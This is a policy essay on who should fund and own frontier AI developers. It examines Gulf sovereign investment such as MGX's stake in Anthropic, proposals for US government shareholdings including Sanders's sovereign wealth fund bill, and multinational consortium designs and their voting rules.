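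But the argument requires partners to replace Chinese suppliers with American ones, and they may use both instead. Lawfare also describes a delegation of 140 senior Emirati officials that went to China to discuss investment, including in emerging technologies. Chinese companies built data centres and telecoms networks across the Gulf, and The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that much of this infrastructure is still operating. China's cheap open models also allow Gulf governments to use AI without taking sides.

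A supporter could accept some Chinese equipment as long as the most powerful clusters run on American chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended continued partnership with the UAE and Saudi Arabia on roughly those lines, with safeguards to stop them overtaking the US in computing power. But G42's break with China is better evidence for selling chips to partners than for taking their money. G42 gave up its Chinese ties to gain an American partner, Microsoft, which invested in G42 rather than taking money from it.

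### Where refused money would go

Sacks has argued that the Biden administration's limits on chip exports "forced these countries into China's arms". He told Fox Business that China "would love to make these deals" (*Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*). That is only a danger if China has something comparable to sell. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that China is so short of AI chips that any it sent to the Gulf would reduce its supply at home. In 2025 Huawei offered Emirati customers a few thousand older chips and remote access to better ones in China, but the offer had attracted little interest by July.

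Some of Trump's officials concluded from this that Huawei was a weak competitor and that Washington could have demanded more from the UAE. Sacks thought it was a reason to move faster. CSIS still considers China a viable alternative because it places fewer restrictions on chip exports and leads in open models. A Gulf government that could not buy American chips could run those models on whatever hardware it had.

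This reasoning applies to chips, but money is different. If OpenAI turned down MGX, the fund could buy more of Anthropic or SpaceX instead. A developer that refuses state money while others accept it may therefore strengthen a competitor, which is a good reason to take the money. That reason would disappear if Washington barred every American developer from taking it. The funds would then have to invest outside the United States, perhaps in Mistral in France. It is unclear how much would go to China.

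### Small stakes

Supporters also argue that partner states gain no control because their holdings are so small. MGX could not outvote Anthropic's founders with its estimated 1 to 3 per cent of the company. The $10 billion that Emirati funds discussed investing in OpenAI would have bought about 0.7 per cent of it at the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI wanted. OpenAI states in its security principles for partner countries that nobody will get access to its models or systems without its direct approval.

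The argument holds if the shares carry no special rights and investors can exert influence only through votes. But outsiders seldom learn what rights private investors receive, and investors have other ways to exert influence. The $10 billion would have been a third of the $30 billion OpenAI was trying to raise, which would have given the company reason to listen to whoever offered it. The UAE is also due to host one of OpenAI's largest sites, so it could withhold the site as well as money.

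Supporters can reply that the UAE has more to lose. It depends on American chips, and MGX's gain on Anthropic alone equals nearly 4 per cent of the country's annual output, so a stake that is small for the developer can be large for the investor. This makes an open threat unlikely, but it gives the developer less protection from an investor that states its preferences privately while the developer still hopes for its money.

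## The case against money from authoritarian states

Opponents of Gulf money describe four dangers that people often conflate. A state investor may gain influence over a developer's decisions, including through private pressure. Its profits may strengthen a repressive government. The relationship may help chips or secrets reach China. And a developer that takes the money may weaken its own argument that democracies should control AI.

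Each claim could be true even if the others were false. Non-voting shares limit an investor's influence but earn the same profit. A ban on exporting chips to the UAE would close one route by which they could reach China, but it would not affect MGX's shareholdings.

The critics include Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, along with security analysts, human rights groups and journalists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave one of the fullest statements of their worries in a July 2025 message to his staff, in which he set out his objections to Gulf money and explained why he would seek it anyway.

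### Amodei's memo

Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024, citing national security, according to Kurko's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (2025). An Emirati firm still became a shareholder by buying stock from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, which had owned about 8 per cent of Anthropic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Otherwise, he feared, authoritarian states could overpower them and abuse their own citizens.

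By the following July, Amodei had changed course. In a message that Wired obtained, he told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, and he accepted that this would enrich "dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his explanation that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a hard principle to run a business on.

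His main reason was the amount of money available. He thought the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest, and that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". $100 billion is about two-thirds of everything the company had raised by October 2026.

Amodei also blamed his competitors, describing a "race to the bottom" in which developers gained an advantage by moving ever closer to Gulf governments. Supporters of state money likewise warn that a refused investment may go to a competitor. Kurko notes that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had joined Trump's Gulf tour that May, while Anthropic was not part of it.

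The trouble with this reasoning is that every developer can use it. OpenAI could also have pointed to xAI, and any concession by one company gives the next a reason to match it. Amodei seems to have understood this, because he set limits. Gulf investment would be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", to keep the investors from gaining leverage over the company.

He doubted the limits would be easy to keep. An investor that might join the next funding round has "soft power", he wrote, because a company hoping for more money finds it harder to refuse the investor's other requests. He also worried that the largest investments might be hard to get without agreeing to some of those requests.

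### Whether the limits held

Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Held Funding Talks With MGX During Mideast Tour* (2025) reports that Amodei met MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, in October 2025 during a tour of the Middle East. Anthropic was not short of money when it approached MGX, since it had closed one of the largest startup financing rounds ever about a month before the meeting.

MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, then invested again in the $65 billion round in May and at the November listing. Varghese reports that it already owned some shares before February, so it has invested at least four times and is the kind of repeat investor Amodei had worried about.

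It is less clear how much MGX invested. Two days before the February round closed, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX planned to invest hundreds of millions of dollars. That would be no more than about 3 per cent of the round and less than 1 per cent of the $100 billion that Amodei had in mind. But $900 million invested at February's valuation would have gained only about $3 billion by the end of Anthropic's first day of trading, and MGX reported a gain of about $20 billion. MGX must have either made most of that gain on shares it bought at other times or invested much more in February than Bloomberg expected.

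The "purely financial" limit appears to have held. MGX's stake is too small for it to outvote Anthropic's founders, and no public evidence shows that MGX has changed an Anthropic decision. Even Biddle, a severe critic, writes in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) that the UAE's influence is probably limited. Whether shareholders have swayed safety decisions at any developer is a broader question.

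After four purchases, the investment is harder to call "narrowly scoped". The soft power Amodei described would have been greatest before the listing, while Anthropic still depended on private rounds, and the best defence against it was having many other willing investors. Anthropic named six co-leaders and 18 other significant investors, including MGX, in the $65 billion round. If MGX had demanded something in return for its money, Anthropic could have asked the other 23 for a little more.

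The listing weakened MGX's position further. Besides the $81.3 billion from the public offering, Anthropic raised $26 billion in a simultaneous private share sale, according to the Chinese business news report *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (界面, 2026). A company that can raise over $100 billion in a week has little reason to give in to one shareholder. But Anthropic can no longer keep MGX's stake small by declining to sell to it, since anyone can buy shares on the Nasdaq.

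Amodei's fear about future funding rounds applies more to OpenAI than to his own company, because OpenAI still needs private investors. MGX can also invest elsewhere. Its stakes in three rival developers gave the UAE the largest private-market exposure to the AI race of any Gulf state, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). EnterpriseAM, a regional business newsletter, interprets this as a neutral investor's strategy of partnering with everyone. A developer competing for MGX's next investment might see it as a reason to accommodate the fund.

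### Profits for a repressive government

The second complaint is that the investment enriches Abu Dhabi's rulers, even if MGX never asks Anthropic for anything. Their holding has gained $20 billion in value. Biddle calls Abu Dhabi a repressive dictatorship and cites the human rights group Freedom House and the US State Department on the UAE's record. He also points to the links to surveillance of G42, which has the same chairman as MGX, Sheikh Tahnoon.

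Defenders usually answer that other people would have bought the shares. That is a good answer to the claim about influence, since a company with plenty of buyers can ignore any one of them, but a poor answer to the objection that the deal enriched dictators. If other investors wanted MGX's shares at the same price, Anthropic could have sold to them and given up almost nothing, and the $20 billion would have gone to pension funds and asset managers. In his memo, Amodei justified enriching dictators by saying that Anthropic needed their money. By 2026 it apparently did not, although he could hardly have been sure of that in July 2025.

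Enriching Abu Dhabi probably does little practical harm, because it was already rich. Its gain on Anthropic equals about 5 per cent of what Mubadala alone manages, and it is hard to name a repressive policy that the UAE could not previously afford. The stronger objection is the moral one that a company should not provide income to such a government, however the government spends it.

Access to AI could do more to help a government repress people than income from investing in AI. Amodei has argued that today's autocracies are limited by their need for people to carry out orders, because people sometimes refuse, and that capable AI would remove this limit. If he is right, a developer should worry most about what it lets a repressive government do with its models. MGX's shares in Anthropic are not publicly known to give it any special right to use Claude.

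Critics also have to decide which governments they object to. Anthropic's May funding round was co-led by GIC and included Temasek, both owned by Singapore's government. Freedom House rates Singapore "partly free" and the UAE "not free". A rule against all state investors would exclude Norway's oil fund, but a narrower rule would require someone to decide which states count as authoritarian and defend that choice.

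### G42 and the path to China

The worry about China centres on G42, which co-founded MGX. G42 used Huawei equipment and worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI on Covid testing, and its investment fund held shares in ByteDance, TikTok's owner. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42 and consider restricting exports to it.

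By then, G42 had begun to move away from China and toward the United States. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both countries. G42 later sold its Chinese shareholdings and removed Chinese equipment, which addressed the ties that outsiders can see. It is much harder for them to find out who is using a rented server or what former business partners still discuss.

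Critics now worry most that a Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips could rent them over the internet from a data centre in Abu Dhabi. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026), an analysis in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, describes this fear about the American rule of July 2026, which lets G42 buy the most advanced processors without limit.

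As a condition of the rule, G42 must become American within nine months, by about April 2027, according to Mattone. In early September The Information reported that G42 was considering American ownership to protect its access to chips, after years of trying to escape suspicion in Washington. An American owner would have more to lose if G42 broke export rules, but finding out who is renting the machines would still depend on the safeguards at the sites.

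Warren objected to an export rule that benefits the UAE firm MGX. One sentence in the 17-page rule commits the Commerce Department to "favorably review" licence applications for chips and servers that involve MGX, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the risks to national security. MGX had earlier used a cryptocurrency linked to Trump's family for a $2 billion investment, which made the favour look worse.

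None of this shows that buying shares in Anthropic sends chips to China. The American government decides where the chips go, and it could refuse MGX's applications while letting MGX keep its shares. Secrets could in principle leak through an investor, because large private investors often see accounts and forecasts that the public does not. They do not normally see a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which would be the most valuable thing to steal. No public evidence suggests that MGX has passed on anything it learned as an investor. The risk of chips reaching China comes from the campus in Abu Dhabi and would remain if MGX sold its stake.

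### Arguing for democracy with an autocracy's money

In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, with the Chinese Communist Party as its example. In an article a few weeks later, Biddle pointed out that the paper did not mention Abu Dhabi's stake, and took the omission as a sign that Anthropic was as "ethically flexible" as its competitors. Anthropic declined to comment, and MGX did not respond. The closest thing to a company reply is the memo from a year earlier, in which Amodei conceded most of the facts.

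The charge of hypocrisy does not show that the paper was wrong about China. A Chinese lead in AI might be dangerous whoever owns Anthropic's shares. The paper may have focused on China because China is a serious competitor in building frontier models, while the UAE is mostly a customer and an investor. But a reader who knows about the stake may wonder whether Anthropic would criticise Emirati surveillance as freely as Chinese surveillance, and the company's silence in June did not resolve that doubt.

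Anthropic could easily fix part of this by stating the size of MGX's holding, and any rights attached to it, whenever it publishes on authoritarian AI. The benefit to MGX's reputation would be harder to undo. Varghese reports that when MGX joined the May round, it said the money would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research". Abu Dhabi can now present itself as a sponsor of AI safety, which may be worth more to its government than another few billion dollars.

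### Democratic governments' own records

Defenders of Gulf money also ask whether democratic governments behave better. The US government owns no shares in Anthropic but has interfered with it more openly than any other government has. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Washington had blacklisted the company twice. The Commerce Department had also barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. MGX has not publicly done anything comparable.

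One of the disputes concerned surveillance, an abuse for which critics also condemn the UAE. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, including a ban on mass surveillance of Americans. Platformer, a technology newsletter, argued that the law did little to restrict such uses and that the Trump administration was already using AI for the kind of domestic monitoring that Anthropic did not want its tools used for.

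This makes it difficult to sort investors into safe democracies and dangerous autocracies, but the two are not equivalent. Americans can vote out an administration, sue it, and read about its conduct in newspapers it does not control. Warren can publicly demand that Lutnick explain a rule that favours MGX, and after the midterm elections her party will have the power to summon him. Nobody in the UAE can do that to Sheikh Tahnoon. An opponent of Gulf money can therefore accept that Washington has treated Anthropic badly and still prefer a government that its citizens can correct.

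## The case for the home government as funder or part-owner

If it matters that citizens can correct the government behind an AI company, the obvious public backer for American developers is the American government. Supporters disagree about what it should do. Some want it to develop the most powerful models itself, as it ran the Manhattan Project. Some want it to hold shares in developers so that households get part of the profits, while others want it to hold enough votes to overrule the executives. The most modest proposal is for the government to lend money, provide land and power, or buy AI services without owning any part of the developers.

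An argument for one form of government funding or ownership can fail to support another. Non-voting shares could pay every household a dividend without changing any decision about safety. A federal loan could get a data centre built sooner but earn the public only interest.

### A government-run project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to surpass human experts within a few years and to give the first country to have it a decisive military advantage. He argued that a start-up could not protect such systems from Chinese spies and that no private chief executive should command them. He also thought that a country with a secure lead could give up some of that lead to work on safety, while companies in a close race could not. He predicted that Washington would step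 in by 2027 or 2028, probably through a joint venture with developers and cloud companies.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, put a similar idea first among its recommendations. It urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at almost any mental task. It also proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so much of the money would go to the companies that build frontier AI now, with the government as their main customer.

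Comparing a national AI project to the Manhattan Project understates the cost. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, which would not pay for a one-gigawatt cluster. To match the $740 billion that the four big technology companies plan to invest in 2026, Congress would have to spend an additional amount equal to most of the defence budget every year. Buying OpenAI and Anthropic outright would cost about $3 trillion at their latest valuations. These costs probably explain why even supporters of a national project talk about contracts and joint ventures.

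Critics object that such a project would speed up the race it is meant to win. The commission openly wanted to race, and China could hardly ignore an American crash programme. Aschenbrenner answers that merging the American developers would end the race among them, leaving one competitor to worry about instead of several. But a project with one goal and a huge budget is hard to stop. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, but almost all his colleagues stayed and the work continued.

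The other worry is the concentration of power. A national project would put the most capable AI under one chain of command, much of it secret. Harry Truman was not told what the Manhattan Project was building while he was vice-president, and learned only after he became president. Amodei's warning that AI could free autocrats from needing people who might refuse orders applies to elected leaders too. Aschenbrenner would reply that the alternative is control by unelected private executives, and that the American government at least has courts, a Congress and established rules for its armed forces. Those checks work best when outsiders know what is going on, which a secret project would make difficult.

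President Trump told TIME in September 2026 that he would not nationalise the frontier developers, but he was more open to the government taking shares in them (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

### Shares for income

The argument for sharing AI's profits starts with the people whose work was used to train the models. Developers used books, code, journalism and conversations by millions of authors, mostly without paying them, and many of the same people could lose work to AI. Supporters often cite Alaska, which invests part of its oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill by U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders.

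OpenAI also supports the idea. In April 2026 it proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest both in frontier developers and in companies that use AI, and could distribute its returns to households (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had first suggested a government stake to Trump in 2025, according to The Star's *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports* (2026).

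The administration's interest became public in early June 2026, when the news site NOTUS reported that officials were discussing a plan for developers to give up shares voluntarily. Trump confirmed the idea a day later, saying that the American public "essentially becomes a partner". He also said his economic views and Sanders's were not that far apart.

On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company and had proposed that other American developers do the same. Reuters, whose account BNN Bloomberg published as *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), could not verify the report. A week earlier, OpenAI had delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request, and two days before the report, the government had lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's newest models. The timing suggests a motive beyond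 generosity, because a company that depends on officials' goodwill to release its next model has an obvious reason to make the government a shareholder.

Later the same day, Reuters reported that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake in Anthropic. The report relied on one unnamed source, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*, though headlines called it a denial by both sides. Anthropic declined to comment and the White House did not immediately respond, according to The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*. The report is good evidence that no formal talks had begun by July, but it doesn't bind either side.

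In the TIME interview, published on 1 October, reporters asked Trump why the government did not take shares in the developers as it had in Intel, the chip maker. "I might. Maybe I could do that," he said. His talks with Altman had begun at least sixteen months earlier, and a stake in a frontier developer was still only a possibility.

### What 5 per cent would buy

Giving the government new shares brings no money into a company, so it should not change the company's total value. If the government receives 5 per cent, every other shareholder's stake shrinks by a twentieth. The table shows what 5 per cent would be worth at recent valuations, in total and for each of about 340 million Americans.

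| Company and date | Valuation | 5 per cent stake | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $43 billion | $125 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $184 |
| Anthropic, at its listing price | $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | $221 |
| Anthropic, after its first day of trading | $1.75 trillion | $87.5 billion | $257 |

Households would receive much less than this each year. If the government paid out 5 per cent of the OpenAI stake annually, as Sanders's bill would allow for his much larger fund, each American would get about $9. Dividends may not cover even that. OpenAI is still making heavy losses, and one sceptic quoted in Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* expects no dividends "in any normal sense for a very long time". The government could sell shares instead, but it would then gain less from any later growth.

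The federal government also already has a claim on future profits through the 21 per cent corporate tax. A 5 per cent share of what is left would add about 4 percentage points. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that economic growth should provide the tax base for shared prosperity, and suggested taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains if AI displaced many workers. Congress could raise several times as much from such taxes as from a 5 per cent holding.

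The best argument for owning shares rather than relying on tax is that shares gain value long before a company pays much tax. OpenAI's valuation rose by almost $400 billion between March and November while it was losing money, and a public fund that owned 5 per cent would have gained about $20 billion. A later Congress would also find it harder to give back shares than to cut a tax rate. The argument becomes much stronger if the stake is larger or the developers' value grows tenfold.

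A 5 per cent stake would carry few votes. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's board, so a government with 5 per cent of the ordinary shares could not choose a director. At Anthropic, the founders' single share outvotes all the others, so a 5 per cent stake would carry about 2.5 per cent of the vote, or slightly more because some investors hold non-voting shares. An ordinary shareholding of that size is a financial asset, and giving the public a say over safety would require different terms.

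It is also unclear how Washington would hold the shares. In June, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans equity in these companies. A 2025 House bill would have a 25-member commission spend two years studying a national wealth fund. Rep. McGarvey's office (2025), which feared "a slush fund for billionaires", said the bill's sponsors wanted political independence and strong ethics rules to come first.

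### Shares for control

Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). His bill, introduced on 18 June, would make AI companies pay a tax in new shares until the Treasury owns half of every class of their stock. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales, including those that run AI data centres, make AI chips or build advanced robots. Among model developers, it would cover those whose models took at least 10^25 operations to train. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, such a run costs roughly $12 million to $56 million, so the bill would cover developers well below the frontier. A company with other lines of business would have to split off its AI business, and the tax would apply only to that part.

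Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund's shares would be worth $7 trillion and could pay each American more than $1,000 a year. Half of OpenAI and Anthropic was worth about $0.9 trillion at the time, so most of the fund would come from chip makers, data-centre owners and the AI divisions of large technology companies.

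The payments would total $350 billion a year. The fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders said the money would come from dividends. Since the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total, nearly as much as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. Sanders might not mind if payouts that large slowed the build-out, but he acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. In the early years, the bill would probably provide control but little income.

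A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes. The president would choose its members from lists from the leaders of the Senate and the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Members would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for neglect or misconduct. The commission would put as many directors on each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency ahead of shareholders' profits, and nobody could sue them for doing so.

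With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any decision that needs a majority, but it would need the support of only a few other shareholders to pass one. Applying the rule to Anthropic would be awkward because the fund would be entitled to half of every class of shares, including the class whose single share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. Two such shares cannot both carry a majority, so lawyers would have to work out how much control the founders kept.

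The bill could do less for safety than its supporters hope. A public owner of every frontier developer could in principle end the race between them by voting for the same pause at each. But the bill forbids the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate rivals' competitive conduct, and a simultaneous pause might well break that rule. The commission could still slow one developer at a time, but this would help that developer's competitors catch up. Supporters could argue that a common safety standard is not competitive conduct, but the courts would have to agree, so Congress would do better to write an explicit exception.

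The bill would also make raising money more expensive. A company would owe the tax again whenever it issued new shares, including shares for employees, although Sanders's office calls it a one-time levy. For every share the company sold to an investor, it would have to give another to the fund. If OpenAI raised $20 billion this way, its existing private shareholders would lose about $10 billion in value to the fund. The burden would be heaviest on developers that depend on outside investors, and it would give all of them a reason to borrow instead.

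Opponents think the commission would be dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* warns of its "sweeping influence" over AI and beyond. Sanders replies that fewer than a dozen technology executives have that influence now. The commission would at least have to publish its votes every quarter, and voters could in time replace the people who appoint it. But the executives run rival companies that can check one another, whereas a single commission would sit on all their boards. The party cap offers only modest protection, because it allows four of the seven members to come from one party, which is a majority.

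Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a government owning half the industry would have every incentive never to let it fail. The bill bans using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could use other money, and households that relied on a yearly cheque would press it to do so. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses if valuations fell. The Treasury would not have paid for its shares, so it would not lose money it had spent, but people would still notice if their dividend halved.

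The bill has one sponsor and has seen no action since it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it (BillTrack50, 2026). Sanders told NPR that Altman was "not enthusiastic" (*Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*). The bill will lapse when this Congress ends, so Sanders will have to introduce it again. Its chances of a hearing will improve in January 2027, when Democrats take over both houses, but Trump could veto it. He might accept some public ownership, since Vice-President Vance said that Trump supports giving Americans a stake, according to a headline in Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership*. Trump has shown much less interest in a commission that could overrule the companies, and he told TIME that regulation could put them out of business.

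### Support without shares

A government can also help pay for frontier AI by making it cheaper to build. Supporters of this approach argue that Washington has things developers lack, such as federal land, cheap credit and a large budget for buying software. Companies would still compete, and no official would sit on their boards. The approach also avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a government regulates a company whose shares it owns.

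Cheaper credit would help noticeably, but not enormously. If a company borrowed three-quarters of the $38 billion that a one-gigawatt data centre costs, a federal guarantee that cut the interest rate by two percentage points would save it about $570 million a year, or 7 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost. The guarantee would cost the Treasury little at first. But if demand for AI collapsed, taxpayers could owe lenders billions for a data centre full of ageing chips, without having received a share of any earlier profits.

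State governments already forgo a lot of revenue through sales-tax exemptions. A 6 per cent tax on the $30 billion of computing hardware in a one-gigawatt cluster would raise $1.8 billion.

That is nearly as much as the $2.013 billion in grants that a May 2026 federal programme gave to IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computing. The government asked for shares in return, including about 1 per cent of GlobalFoundries, according to Deutscher. The programme doesn't fund frontier AI, and the whole sum would cover about a twentieth of a one-gigawatt cluster, so it is interesting mainly as a precedent. The government paid for those shares with grants, whereas OpenAI's 5 per cent would be a gift. A developer that received a large federal loan could reasonably expect officials to ask for equity too.

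Washington has more to offer developers as a customer. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) cited insiders who said the company stood to lose tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. That is comparable to the value of a 5 per cent stake. The insiders also thought rival models would need months to come close to Claude, so the Pentagon also had something to lose.

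### Political direction of safety rules

The Pentagon dispute is also the best evidence for a worry about all four proposals, that politicians would use public money to change a developer's safety rules. The government was only a customer, but it could withdraw its business and discourage others from dealing with Anthropic to punish the company for keeping its limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. The government's June order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models added to the pressure, and senior technical staff went to Washington to settle the dispute, according to the Miami Herald.

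Defenders of public ownership can argue that since Washington already interferes, it should do so through published votes and an independent board rather than through blacklists and urgent orders. Sanders's commission would have to record how it voted, and the president could not easily dismiss its members. Government pressure can also favour caution. The administration asked the developer of GPT-5.6 to delay it, and a company that feared losing ground to a rival might not have waited on its own.

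But ownership would add to the government's existing powers. The Pentagon could still cancel contracts over a dispute while public directors debated the same dispute in the boardroom, and it is uncertain which side they would take. One seat on Sanders's commission is for a privacy expert, but privacy is not among the five goals that its directors must promote. Public safety is, and an administration that wanted to use Claude for surveillance would say it was protecting public safety. A bill meant to protect limits like Anthropic's would need to name them.

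## The case for a consortium of states

If the American government owned part of a frontier developer, a single administration could still pressure it, and people in other countries would have no vote. Supporters of a state consortium want several governments to jointly fund and govern one AI project so that each can check the others. Many of them also want the project to have no serious rival so that, like Aschenbrenner's national project, it could slow down without being overtaken.

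### Three designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the strictest version. One heavily guarded facility, perhaps in Singapore, would be the only place in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Member states would support it under a treaty and share its discoveries. They would also order cloud companies to refuse any other training run above 10^24 operations, a size that costs only about $1 million to $6 million on Denain and Wu's assumptions. Hausenloy and colleagues did not settle contribution shares, voting weights, ownership of the models or rules for leaving, and they set aside whether governments would agree to the ban. *Taking control* (2023) presents the same facility as a form of democratic oversight, but that claim is hard to judge without knowing who would vote.

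Other plans take CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a "CERN for AI". *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, sets out a detailed version. The institution would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, with about €25 billion going to data centres. The EU, member governments and private partners would pay, and Britain, Switzerland and Canada would join as founders. The institution would license its closed models to trusted companies, though a company that funded a particular programme could receive part of the rights.

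The budget is roughly $34 billion to $40 billion, which is what Epoch AI expects OpenAI to spend on compute in eight to ten months of 2026. The comparison with CERN also has limits. Chatham House points out that CERN has concentrated on fundamental science, and frontier models are much more attractive to spies and customers than particle measurements are.

Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, is a closer commercial match for AI. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 to run a global communications network. Members invested capital, paid for their use of the network and earned a return. Intelsat owned the satellites, and members had free access to its inventions and technical data. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had set up, managed the system and hired other firms to build it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International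 AGI Governance* (2025) recommends studying it alongside CERN and the Manhattan Project, because AI will probably serve mostly commercial users too.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on that history. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would provide 52 per cent of the capital, and the other eight founders would together provide 15 per cent. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would receive 10 per cent, and other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. The consortium would hire a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic to build the models but would own them itself.

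Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which would mean $520 billion from the US government. That looks too high for a single run. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, a run that costs $500 million in 2026 would cost $17 billion in 2030. But Forethought wants the consortium to train at three to ten times the scale anyone else would, and a cluster can cost ten times as much as one run on it. On those figures, the consortium's cluster could cost $500 billion to $1.7 trillion.

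### How the votes would work

Intelsat weighted votes by use of the network. The United States made more international calls than any other member, and long-distance calls to places such as Hawaii counted too, so it began with 60.1 per cent of the votes. A limit on new members' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5 per cent, and no decision could pass without US support. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of members holding another 12.5 per cent, which had to include some Europeans. For budgets, contracts and launches, that requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days of disagreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not stop them. Members took most decisions unanimously.

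To see how such rules would affect a decision about safety, suppose six governments put $100 billion into an AI consortium. The United States pays $52 billion, Germany $18 billion, Japan $14 billion, Britain $10 billion, Canada $4 billion and the Netherlands $2 billion. One of them then proposes pausing a training run.

| Rule | Needed to pause | Who can block a pause |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | Four of the six members | Any three members |
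| Votes by contribution | More than half the money | The United States alone |
| Both money and members | Two-thirds of the money and four members | The United States alone, or any three members |

If each state had one vote, Japan, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands could impose a pause on the two largest funders while paying 30 per cent of the bill. The United States would be unlikely to join on those terms. If votes were weighted by contribution, the other five states, with 48 per cent between them, could neither force a pause nor prevent one. Under the combined rule, the United States would keep its veto but need three partners to pass a decision. Any three would be enough, since even the three smallest would bring the total to 68 per cent.

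This assumes that training continues unless members vote to stop it. If each run instead needed approval to start and again at set stages, any members who could have blocked a pause could block the run. Under the combined rule, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands could then halt training with 16 per cent of the money between them. For a consortium worried about safety, the choice of default may matter more than the voting weights.

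Petropoulos and colleagues would weight votes partly by investment and require a weighted supermajority for major decisions. Forethought's AI treaty comes closer to the combined rule in the table because it requires two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders for major decisions. But the plain-English draft at the end of the proposal leaves out the founders requirement. Companies' shares would carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23 per cent on sale, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 per cent, and could make every major decision alone under that draft. The treaty would have to fix the American vote at 52 per cent to prevent that.

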